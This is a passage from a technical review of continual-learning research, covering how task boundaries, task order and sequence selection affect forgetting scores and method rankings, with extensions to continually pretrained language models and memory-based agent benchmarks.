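The task boundaries also changed the training. The network trained on each task repeatedly until its validation error stopped improving, then moved to the next. It could revisit 44 days of traffic many times under one division, but only nine days under another. Dividing one recording in three ways in effect created three streams. The experiment is therefore better evidence that task length affects the whole training procedure than that it affects scoring alone.

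### Moving each boundary by a day

Filat and colleagues also propose a check that an experimenter can run before training any network. It estimates how much the character of the task sequence would change if the boundaries moved slightly:

1. Measure the distance between the traffic in every two tasks. They use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift in values that turns one distribution into the other.
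2. Put the distances between neighbouring tasks in one list and those between tasks further apart in another. The first list describes how abruptly the traffic changes from task to task, and the second how far later traffic departs from earlier traffic.
3. Move each boundary at random by up to one day and draw up both lists again.
4. Work out how far each list has changed, d₁ and d₂, and combine them as D = √(½d₁² + ½d₂²). The sensitivity is the average of D over the random moves.

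The sensitivity averaged 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks. The 44-day division had the lowest sensitivity, although it produced the most unusual results. These findings are compatible because one day is a much smaller share of a 44-day task than of a 9-day task.

In this experiment, divisions with similar task sequences, as measured by the same distance D, did not lead to similar results. The 30-day and 44-day divisions are the closest pair, at 0.75, compared with 0.85 for 9 and 30 days and 1.19 for 9 and 44 days. But the average errors of the four methods were about 11 at 30 days and between 27 and 31 at 44 days, a far bigger difference than between 9 and 30 days. Retraining the methods after moving the boundaries by a day would show whether a high sensitivity goes with unstable rankings, but Filat and colleagues did not do this.

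### A learner that cannot see the boundaries

According to Korte and colleagues, an outcome depends partly on the learner's current state, which depends on its earlier training. The division into tasks can therefore affect a result in two ways. It directly affects the forgetting score, which is calculated by comparing tasks, and it can change the training and therefore the learner. If the training procedure doesn't use the task boundaries, only the first effect remains. Korte and colleagues predict that such a learner will have the same accuracy on every example under any division, while its forgetting and transfer scores change.

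Even the ranking of two learners can change in this way. In an invented example, two networks learn four digits in a single pass, one digit after another. The first network's accuracy on a digit falls from 100% to 40% when the next digit arrives, then stays there. The second network loses 20 percentage points on every old digit each time a new one arrives.

| | Sudden loss | Gradual loss |
|---|---|---|
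| Forgetting, four tasks of one digit | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Forgetting, two tasks of two digits | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Final average accuracy, either way | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The first network seems to forget more with one digit per task but less with two, because in the two-digit case it has already lost most of its accuracy on the first digit by the first test of task 1. The networks and their final accuracies are the same in both rows, so anyone comparing forgetting scores should also check final accuracy.

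Many methods use the boundaries between tasks. Like EWC, LwF acts when a task ends, saving a copy of the network. Some networks have a separate output layer for each task, and some replay methods update their store between tasks. Even plain training depends on the boundaries if it makes several passes over each task's data. The learning rules in ASP and SpikeDyn, however, do not use the boundaries.

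Korte and colleagues cite the traffic experiment as consistent with their prediction because forgetting and backward transfer changed with the division. But average error also changed, nearly tripling for plain fine-tuning between 30 and 44 days, and it should stay the same if training doesn't depend on the task boundaries. Training did depend on them here, because the learner made repeated passes over each task. A proper test would be easy to run. It would train a network once in a single pass, save its predictions along the way, and score them under several divisions.

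### The size and make-up of a task

Korte and colleagues' own experiment, in which a student network copies a teacher network with drifting weights, does not test the prediction either. The researchers divided the teacher's path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks with 2,000, 1,000 or 200 training examples each, keeping the total at 10,000. With more and smaller tasks, the student ended with larger errors on the parts of the path that differed most from the final task. It did better on parts that resembled the final task, even if they had come much earlier.

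However, each task used the teacher as it was at a single point on the path, so the student learned from five versions of the teacher with 5 tasks and from fifty with 50. Changing the division therefore also changed the training examples. The student made ten passes over each task before starting the next. The experiment shows that using finer tasks changed what this student retained, but it cannot distinguish the effect of the task boundaries from the effect of the different data.

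Small tasks can hurt some methods far more than others, as the collapse of prompt-tuning methods with one or two classes per task already suggested. *STABLE* (Li, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the rest of a large network frozen. The experiments used ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, paintings and other renditions in 200 classes. With 10 tasks of 20 classes, LoRA reached 64.34% accuracy using the Adam optimizer. With 100 tasks of two classes, it reached 0.66%, where guessing would give 0.5%. The two runs started from different pretrained networks, so task size may not explain the whole collapse.

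In the 100-task results, the ranking of LoRA and prompts also reversed between the two protocols. When the networks trained on all the classes together, LoRA scored 79.85% and prompts scored 72.23%. On the consecutive stream, still trained with Adam, prompts scored 68.01% and LoRA scored close to chance. Li and colleagues then replaced Adam with a procedure that pulls the weights back towards their values at the end of the previous task, and pulls harder when they move beyond a set distance. LoRA rose to 73.12% and prompts to 72.99%. The reversal therefore came from combining LoRA with Adam.

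Experimenters also choose which examples to put in the same task. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning*, Jhajj and Lin (2025) divided a database of 272,115 facts into four tasks, either by keeping all facts with the same type of relation together or by assigning facts at random. The random division amounts to a shuffled stream with three boundaries added. They ran each method with five random seeds.

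| Division | Forgetting, plain training | Forgetting, EWC |
|---|---|---|
| By type of relation | 12.62% | 6.85% |
| At random | 2.81% | 5.08% |

EWC nearly halved forgetting when tasks were divided by relation and nearly doubled it when they were divided at random. Jhajj and Lin stress that EWC's own results vary less between the two divisions, but the table also shows that the division changes which method forgets less. This may be because random tasks overlap, so later training can improve the network on earlier facts, and a penalty on weight changes limits that improvement. Jhajj and Lin do not give final accuracy for the random tasks, so it is unclear which method was better on them overall. On the relation-based tasks, a network trained with a weaker EWC penalty forgot slightly more than one trained with the strongest penalty but had a better final score.

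### The order of the tasks

Even with the tasks fixed, their order can matter more than random variation between runs. Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, trained small networks to classify striped patterns. They made 21 sets of three tasks and swapped the second and third task in each. On average, one order produced 0.11 more forgetting and 0.06 lower accuracy than the other. In a second experiment with six tasks, changing only the random seed shifted forgetting by about 0.005, while changing the order shifted it significantly more.

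Bell and Lawrence then tried to choose a good task order in advance. The order with the longest total distance between neighbouring tasks had 0.056 less forgetting than the one with the shortest, the opposite of what they expected. They suggest that larger steps may keep the network's representations of the tasks apart.

In practice, an experimenter seldom knows the true distances between tasks. Bell and Lawrence therefore estimated them from the network itself, using

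c(j, k) = gₖᵀ Hⱼ gₖ

Here gₖ is the gradient for the new task k, measured on a network that has just learned task j, and Hⱼ describes how the error on task j curves around that point. A large value means the error on the old task curves steeply upwards in the direction the new task would first push the weights. On the striped patterns, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the order with the largest total had between 0.035 and 0.105 less forgetting than the order with the smallest. But the order with the largest total was significantly better than a random order only on MNIST. The effect was also smaller with ten tasks from CIFAR-100 than with five from CIFAR-10, though both the dataset and the number of tasks differed.

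Task order also affects the upper bounds on forgetting that Cao and colleagues proved, which weight the differences between tasks according to when each task comes. Rearranging the tasks can tighten the bound even if the method stays the same, although a tighter bound does not guarantee less forgetting.

For ranking methods, the more important issue is whether a few random orders are enough. *The Lie of the Average* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this by trying every arrangement of a small problem. Six classes can be split into three pairs in 15 ways, and the pairs can be put in six orders, which makes 90 arrangements. The table compares the true worst and best final accuracies on six CIFAR-100 classes with the worst results from two tests that need less computation. One uses three random arrangements, as most papers do, and the other is EDGE, which the paper proposes. L2P and RanPAC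 start from a pretrained network, and DER adds new parts to a network as tasks arrive.

| Method | True worst | True best | Worst of three random | Worst with EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P (prompts) | 71.8% | 92.5% | 83.8% | 72.8% |
| RanPAC | 98.5% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| EWC | 12.5% | 39.0% | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| DER | 16.8% | 45.5% | 24.2% | 26.4% |

L2P's accuracy varied by more than 20 points, while RanPAC's hardly changed with the order because RanPAC freezes its features after the first task and then relies on random projections, much like RanDumb. EWC had a better worst case than DER across three random arrangements, but a worse one across the full set of 90.

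EDGE also tests only three arrangements, but it chooses two of them for their expected difficulty. It estimates how similar the classes are from a language model's representation of their names. The hard arrangement puts similar classes, such as apples and pears, in the same task and makes successive tasks as different as possible. The easy one does the reverse, and the third is random. EDGE ranks EWC and DER correctly in the worst case, but it overestimates DER's worst result by more than nine points. Lai and colleagues vary the pairing of classes and the order of tasks together, so their results do not show how much each contributes.

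The same caution applies to SpikeDyn's confusion of fours with nines, which Putra and Shafique observed on a single class order.

### Searching for hard sequences

A more elaborate approach is to search for sequences on which current methods do badly. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CLDyB*, start from a pool of 26 image datasets with 2,403 classes and build a sequence of ten tasks, each with 20 classes. The first task is random. For each later one, the program proposes groups of classes that the networks in their current state find hard to tell apart. It then trains the networks on some of these candidates, looks one task further ahead, and keeps the candidate with the highest expected reward:

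reward = average forgetting − average accuracy just after learning

A candidate can therefore score highly because it makes the networks forget or because they cannot learn it well in the first place.

Chen and colleagues ran the search on five methods and then tested the resulting sequences on four others. The sequences were also hard for those four, so their difficulty was not due only to quirks of the five methods used in the search. Across all nine methods, final accuracy was 26% lower than on random sequences from the pool.

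The ranking of seven methods on the hard sequences had a correlation of 0.964 with their ranking on randomly ordered tasks from datasets outside the pool. The hard sequences lowered scores a great deal but swapped only two neighbouring methods in the ranking. The correlation was 0.643 for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R.

The comparison with the standard benchmarks is less reliable. Chen and colleagues copied the benchmark scores from other papers, where the experimental settings may have differed. Much of the mismatch on CIFAR-100 comes from replay, which ranked last of the seven methods there but fourth on the new datasets. The hard sequences also draw on a much more varied pool of images. Showing that the search itself improves the ranking would require comparing these sequences with random ones from the same pool.

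When the search targeted one method at a time, the hardest sequences differed by method. Sequences of dissimilar tasks were hard for LAE, which averages weights over time, and for AFEC, a relative of EWC, while sequences of similar tasks were hard for two replay methods. A sequence built against one kind of method may therefore make another kind look better than it is.

### Choosing sequences because they cause forgetting

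*Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (Faber, Smendowski and Corizzo, July 2026) presents a framework for building benchmarks for systems that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag what is unusual. The data come without reliable task boundaries, and arbitrary cuts can produce tasks that are nearly identical or impossible to learn. A sequence of tasks qualifies only if some strong reference method can learn it and a model given plain sequential training both fails to solve it and forgets earlier tasks.

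Before that, they filter the candidate tasks by training one expert on each and testing it on all the others. They mark a task for removal as too easy if experts from more than two other tasks do at least 90% as well on it as its best expert. They also mark tasks whose experts do well on too many other tasks.

The finished benchmarks cause a lot of forgetting. In the longest one, with 13 tasks, one type of detector scored 42.9 with plain training, 82.6 with replay and 95.6 with a separate expert for each task, on a scale where guessing scores 50. These results are not evidence that forgetting is common in network traffic, because the selection made forgetting likely. The gap between plain training and replay may also be larger than it would be on unselected traffic.

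Selecting sequences on which forgetting occurs is reasonable for comparing ways to prevent it. But the selection also removes tasks that a network could handle using what it learned elsewhere, which reduces the advantage of methods that are good at reusing knowledge.

Faber and colleagues reduce the circularity by using three types of detector to select the tasks and four different ones to validate the result. They also publish six orders for each benchmark, including easy to hard, hard to easy, gradual change and abrupt change. They set no fixed threshold for forgetting, which avoids an arbitrary cut-off but leaves room for judgement about which sequences to accept. One of their five benchmarks, which has three tasks, shows only a little forgetting. Reporting the rejected sequences would let readers see how much the selection affects the results.

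The ordinary consecutive protocol has a milder form of the same problem. Researchers sort MNIST by digit because doing so causes forgetting, and the size of the effect is weak evidence of how often a device would encounter such a stream.

### The case for fixed benchmarks

Fixed benchmarks have practical advantages over sequences tailored to each method. If every method trains on the same tasks in the same order, differences between their scores cannot come from the division. Fixed benchmarks are also easy to rebuild, so researchers can compare a new method with old results. A search like the one in *CLDyB* trains networks on many candidate tasks that it then discards, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation. If the search runs separately for each method, the methods are also tested on different task sequences.

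Many "fixed" benchmarks leave important details open. Korte and colleagues reviewed 14, from Split MNIST to tests for language models and robots. They point out that the class groups in Split CIFAR-100 vary, and that its usual random split leaves open whether a task contains similar or very different classes. Only one of the 14, a set of robot tasks called LIBERO, specifies what varies within its tasks and what stays the same. None varies how abruptly the data change while keeping the presentation schedule fixed, or the reverse, so results on these benchmarks cannot show which of the two matters.

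A comparison on one benchmark still shows real differences between methods under those conditions. The missing details matter when someone expects the methods to rank the same way elsewhere. Publishing the exact class groups and orders with the results would supply some of these details with almost no extra work, and running every method on several published orders would take far less work than a search.

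## Whether the contrast carries over to language models and agents

Most of the experiments so far trained small networks to sort images into classes. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train it on an enormous shuffled mixture of web pages, books, code and other sources, so old and new material appear in no meaningful order. Korte and colleagues note that this is true even of models whose developers have published the training data in sequence.

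The order of the data becomes an issue when developers continue training a language model on new material. They can add this material to the old mixture or train on it alone. If it covers several domains, such as encyclopaedia articles, code and scientific papers, they can mix the domains or, as in the consecutive protocol, finish each before starting the next.

Training a language model on one domain at a time is not an exact counterpart to training a classifier on one class at a time, because different domains share many tokens. A long run of sevens lowers a classifier's scores for the other nine digits, but a long run of scientific papers still includes most common English words. The problem is therefore closer to domain-incremental than to class-incremental learning. A change of language is a larger shift, because most of the words change too.

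### Updating a model with a new corpus

In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) compared training in two stages with training on all the data together. They began with a model trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English collection from 2020. They then trained it on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection with many of the same kinds of sources, or 200 billion tokens of German web pages. Most of the models had 405 million weights.

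The learning rate strongly affected the result. Developers usually raise it to a peak early in pretraining and then lower it along a cosine curve:

η = η_min + ½ · (η_max − η_min) · (1 + cos(πs))

Here s goes from 0 at the peak to 1 at the end of training. In these runs the learning rate fell from 0.0003 to 0.00003. Continuing at the low final rate caused the least forgetting, but the model learned German less well. Raising the rate again and repeating the decline gave the best results on new data but caused more forgetting. A higher peak increased both learning and forgetting.

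To reduce the forgetting, Ibrahim and colleagues replaced part of the new data with text from the Pile, keeping the total amount of training constant. The table gives the final loss on unseen text, where lower is better. Before the second stage, the loss on the Pile was 2.17.

| Share of replay | Pile, after SlimPajama | SlimPajama | Pile, after German | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
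| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | not tested | not tested | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Both collections together from the start | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Training on German alone raised the loss on the Pile by 1.39. A model trained on both collections together had a loss of 2.26, so about 0.09 of that increase would have occurred even without training in stages. The remaining 1.30 came from the order of the data and the accompanying second learning-rate cycle. Average accuracy on English benchmarks fell from 33.95% to 29.20%, but only to 32.48% with 25% replay.

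In the German experiment, 1% replay removed more than half of the increase in loss, and with 25% replay the average of the two losses matched that of joint training. The change from the Pile to SlimPajama, both English collections, caused much less forgetting, and 5% replay brought the average loss to within 0.02 of joint training. The German experiment is closer to the strict protocol, because SlimPajama contains the same kinds of text as the Pile and so much of the old material returned even without replay.

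Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the English experiment with a model of about 10 billion weights. Without replay, the loss on the Pile rose by 0.23, compared with 0.27 for the smaller model. This fits Verwimp and colleagues' suggestion that larger models forget less, but the difference is small for a model about 24 times the size.

Other developers have used replay on a larger scale. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a project that trained DeepSeek-V2 on a further 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its general language ability.

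### One domain at a time

The SlimPajama runs above drew every batch from a mixture of seven domains. In another run, Ibrahim and colleagues trained on the same domains one after another, from largest to smallest. The sequence began with about 156 billion tokens of web pages from Common Crawl and ended with about 10 billion from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They raised and lowered the learning rate for each domain and replayed text from earlier domains.

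The results were poor, although the model received as much training in total as in the mixed run. Besides forgetting, the model had particular difficulty adapting to each new domain. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend updating general-purpose models on a mixture wherever possible.

This run does not isolate the effect of order, because the learning rate went through seven cycles instead of one. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the repeated increases caused part of the difficulty, since raising the rate can cause forgetting by itself. They proposed schedules that hold the rate constant from one dataset to the next, but did not test them on the domain-by-domain stream.

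After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model for particular uses. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Reinforcement learning might cause less forgetting because it strengthens answers the model already sometimes gives, so it may need smaller changes to the weights.

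That is a reason to run the comparison, but it doesn't establish the result. *CGL*, a 2026 paper on training agents to use apps whose interfaces keep changing, lists forgetting and slow adaptation as problems of existing work with either kind of training. Its method combines both kinds of training to balance retention and adaptation. Showing that one kind causes less forgetting would require training models with each on the same tasks, both mixed and consecutive, and comparing them at equal accuracy on the newest task. Otherwise, a method that had learned less could appear to retain more.

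Korte and colleagues point to a related difficulty in measuring forgetting between pretraining and later stages. The later stage may change both the data and the training objective, and either change could cause a drop in performance.

### Changing the order of the training data

Two 2026 studies trained small language models on separate datasets in several orders. In *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns*, Khadangi (2026) trained models for 10,000 steps on web text from C4, 10,000 on Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103 and 2,000 on school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

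Khadangi's model, TRC², adds two pathways to a standard design. One, loosely based on the thalamus, adjusts how each layer processes the output of the layer before it. The other, based on the hippocampus, stores surprising internal states and replays earlier text. During training, TRC² increases replay when its measured forgetting grows.

The main retention score is the increase in log-perplexity on earlier datasets, averaged over the run, so a lower score means less forgetting. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 38 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 38 equally likely tokens. The versions of TRC² scored between 0.44 and 0.50, and the comparison models between 1.07 and 1.41. The table gives final perplexities and retention scores for the version that forgot least, with and without its added pathways.

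| Version | C4 | WikiText-103 | GSM8K | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 990 | 69 | 31 | 0.44 |
| Without the thalamic pathway | 1,285 | 55 | 31 | 0.56 |
| Without memory and replay | 2,016 | 613 | 27 | 0.76 |
| Without either | 2,050 | 550 | 27 | 0.78 |

Even the full model forgot C4 badly. Its perplexity on that dataset rose from 38 just after training on it to 990 at the end. The average understates much of this because it covers the whole run, including the long period before training on GSM8K began. Someone who saw only the 0.44 could easily think the model had kept most of what it learned.

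Memory and replay account for most of the difference between the versions in the table, and none of the comparison methods is a replay method. But the version with neither still forgot less than every comparison model, so some of TRC²'s lead must come from other differences in design or training.

Khadangi then trained the models on the other five possible orders of the three datasets. TRC² forgot the least in every order, and its results varied less than those of the comparison models, which varied widely, especially when C4 came late. Khadangi calls these orders "shuffled", but each still presents one dataset at a time. C4 has five times as many training steps as GSM8K, so putting it last also gives a model much longer to forget the other two. The results therefore combine the effects of order and the amount of later training.

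Atmuri and Bhogarajula (2026), in *The Art of Not Forgetting*, tested a very different model, CMP, on 15 text domains, including Shakespeare, the source code of Python and a collection in Hindi. CMP represents pairs of bytes with fixed random features, stores patterns in a memory, and predicts the next byte from a weighted sum of its features. Like RanDumb, it never trains its input features, and it doesn't send errors back through earlier layers. But it adjusts its output weights to correct errors as it trains, so the order of training can still affect it.

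Atmuri and Bhogarajula measured forgetting as the increase in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Among models with about 6.5 million weights and the same training data, bits per byte on earlier domains rose by 0.15 for CMP, 2.79 for a plain Transformer (the standard design for language models) and 2.25 for a Transformer with a version of EWC. CMP was also much less accurate than the Transformer, so it had less learned performance to lose. On Split MNIST, CMP did no better than a version without its sparse features.

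Before comparing forgetting, they also checked whether the model had learned the material. With 150,000 bytes of training data, the Transformer overfitted and predicted text worse than a simple table of byte pairs. They discarded those runs and increased the training data to 3.8 million bytes, because forgetting scores mean little for a model that has not learned the material.

To test the effect of order, they trained CMP on five domains with the smaller amount of data. Forgetting was 0.44 with the original order reversed and 0.33 with a random order. They report 0.2353 for the original order, but this is identical to the result of one of their full 15-domain runs and may come from that run. The other two results still differ by about a third. They did not test the Transformer in different orders, so the experiment can't show whether CMP is less sensitive to order than the Transformer.

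### Agents that learn without changing their weights

An agent is a system in which a language model works through a problem in steps, using tools such as a database or a command line. Many agents learn from experience by keeping a record of it as text. The record may be the full history of earlier work, given to the model again with each new problem, or a set of notes that the agent writes and searches. The model's weights do not change, so new experience can't overwrite old knowledge the way new training does in a classifier.

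*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents on six kinds of work: software engineering, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, database queries, sales forecasting and poker. In each, an agent solves a sequence of problems that share a hidden structure. In the database task, for example, it answers 40 questions about product reviews stored under obscure names, such as "vrf" for whether a purchase was verified. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more reward for using fewer. An agent that remembers what the names mean should need fewer queries on later questions.

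Halfway through, the tables get new names and some data change format, so part of what the agent has learned is now wrong. In a stream of digits, by contrast, a zero is still a zero after training on nines. An agent that kept everything it had learned about the database would do worse than one that dropped the outdated parts.

To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start for every problem. The gain on a problem is the difference in reward. To compare tasks with different scales, they divide by the largest improvement that was possible:

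normalised gain = (R_with − R_without) / (R_max − R_without)

If an agent averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

The models in the study came out between December 2025 and April 2026, so the scores apply to that generation of models. The table gives normalised gains averaged over the six tasks. Mem0 extracts facts and retrieves the most relevant ones, and ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after each problem. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that shorten their history as it grows.

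| What the agent keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Its own notes | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Shortened history (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% | not tested |
| Mem0 | not tested | 20.2% | not tested |
| ACE | not tested | 8.6% | not tested |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. This holds for most comparisons within a model, but Mem0 equalled the full history with GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more from its own notes than from the full history. Some differences are small compared with the uncertainty. For example, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 with full history is 9.1 points either side of the score.

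The gain varied greatly between tasks. Claude Code reached 65.1% on sales forecasting and 43.6% on the database. The best system overall, Sonnet 4.6 with full history, learned almost nothing from the disease studies and gained little in poker or software engineering.

The radio task comes closest to a consecutive class stream. Across 90 scans, an agent has to report every occupied channel, including those that are currently silent. Leaving out a channel because it has not appeared recently lowers the score, much as failing to recognise zeros does at the end of a run of digits. Sonnet 4.6 with full history improved steadily.

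A low gain doesn't necessarily indicate forgetting, because the agent may never have found the hidden structure. Asawa and colleagues therefore measure stability as the gain on the first problem after each change in conditions, and plasticity as the gain on later problems before the next change. GPT-5.4 with full history showed almost no stability, and its gain came from repeated experience of the current conditions. But this stability measure tests whether old knowledge helps in new conditions, whereas the forgetting score for classifiers tests old knowledge on old tasks.

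Agents with the complete history also relied too much on recent problems and too little on earlier ones that were still relevant. This resembles a classifier's bias towards its latest class, although the agents had lost no records and their weights had not changed. Agents also sometimes held on to wrong early conclusions after feedback had contradicted them.

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026), a benchmark of agents on office work, still describes continual learning as a key challenge for current agent software. In its main setting, an agent must pass each level to unlock the next, so a weaker agent gets a shorter stream. Korte and colleagues raise this issue for agents in general. Because an agent's actions partly determine what it experiences, two agents on the same benchmark may learn from different streams.

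### Task sequences that give memory something to do

The choice of task sequence can also hide differences between memory systems. *AgentCL*, a June 2026 benchmark by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, compares two kinds of sequence in coding, research and language reasoning. In a controlled sequence, later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. A naive sequence does not ensure that anything from the early tasks will be useful later.

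Controlled sequences showed clearer differences between memory designs than naive sequences, which showed almost no difference. Shuffling the digits also greatly reduced the measured difference between STDP and ASP, but it did so by removing most of the need to retain old material. In a naive agent sequence, the old material may have no use even if it is retained.

A sequence of tasks is therefore a good test of an agent's memory only if researchers know which earlier experience should help with which later task. Building these overlaps into the sequence favours agents that reuse what they know, just as sorting images by class favours methods that resist forgetting. The differences between agents may not be the same size in ordinary work, where useful overlaps are less regular.

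### Records that an agent keeps but does not use

In a classifier, forgetting usually means the weights no longer produce the right answer. But an agent can fail while its records still contain the right answer, because it does not search for the answer, retrieves something else, or applies the answer to the wrong problem.

In *SCLATE* (2026), Gemini-3.7F used 7.6% of its tool calls to search its past sessions, while the other models used at most 1.6%. Gemini-3.7F also recovered rules from earlier sessions without a memory system, which is consistent with it having the highest accuracy of the models tested without one. Every memory system gave better results than no memory, but adding one to the agent software's built-in memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

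Stored instructions can also interfere with one another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested an agent on several families of code-repair problems that recurred over 12 rounds. An instruction learned from one family could make the agent worse at another. When the agent retrieved only instructions from the matching family, average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816, with the stored instructions unchanged.

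A further test used 27 pairs of streams in random order. Separate memories scored 0.063 higher than a shared memory and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory, so sharing a memory was slightly worse than never updating it. The agent's weights stayed fixed, so weight changes can't explain this interference. Keeping separate memories requires knowing which family each problem belongs to, much as task-incremental learning requires a task label.

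Checking performance on old tasks before accepting a change may also help. Wang (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, studied programs that repeatedly revise an agent to improve it, and found that improvements accumulated only when the process included safeguards against losing earlier gains. Like replay, such checks require continued access to earlier tasks or their results.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that establishing continual learning takes more than a stored record or a higher score on one task. An improvement should survive delay and interference, be revisable when the facts change, and carry over to new cases. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* adds that a system should combine new facts with older knowledge and recognise what it does not know. A forgetting score measures only some of what these two papers require.

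### What carries over from small classifiers

The basic result holds for language models whose weights keep changing. Training only on new material can seriously damage old abilities, especially when the new material differs more from the old. Replaying a small share of the old data repairs much of the damage. The experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues are good evidence for this because they include models trained on all the same data together.

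The evidence on rankings is much weaker. Ibrahim and colleagues tested variations of one training method. Khadangi compared different methods, but only on consecutive data, as did Atmuri and Bhogarajula. None of these studies can show whether the best method on mixed domains is also the best on one domain at a time. The nearest evidence is the reversed ranking of LoRA and prompts in *STABLE*, which used pretrained image networks.

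Pretraining also makes it harder to tell what a model has retained. If a model still does well on Wikipedia articles after training on mathematics, that ability may come from the latest Wikipedia stage or from pretraining. Khadangi avoids this problem by training from random weights, and Ibrahim and colleagues avoid it by using a known collection of training data. Outside experimenters can do neither with most released models. Asawa and colleagues instead invent database names and other details that a model could not have learned beforehand.

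The ban on stored examples serves no purpose for agents, which learn by storing experience. They are limited instead by how much text the model can read at once, what reading it costs, and whether they find the right record. Keeping the full history gave the highest average gain in *Continual Learning Bench*, but each task had only tens of problems. An agent that works for months would eventually have to shorten or discard its history, and would then have to choose what to keep, just as a replay method with a small buffer does.
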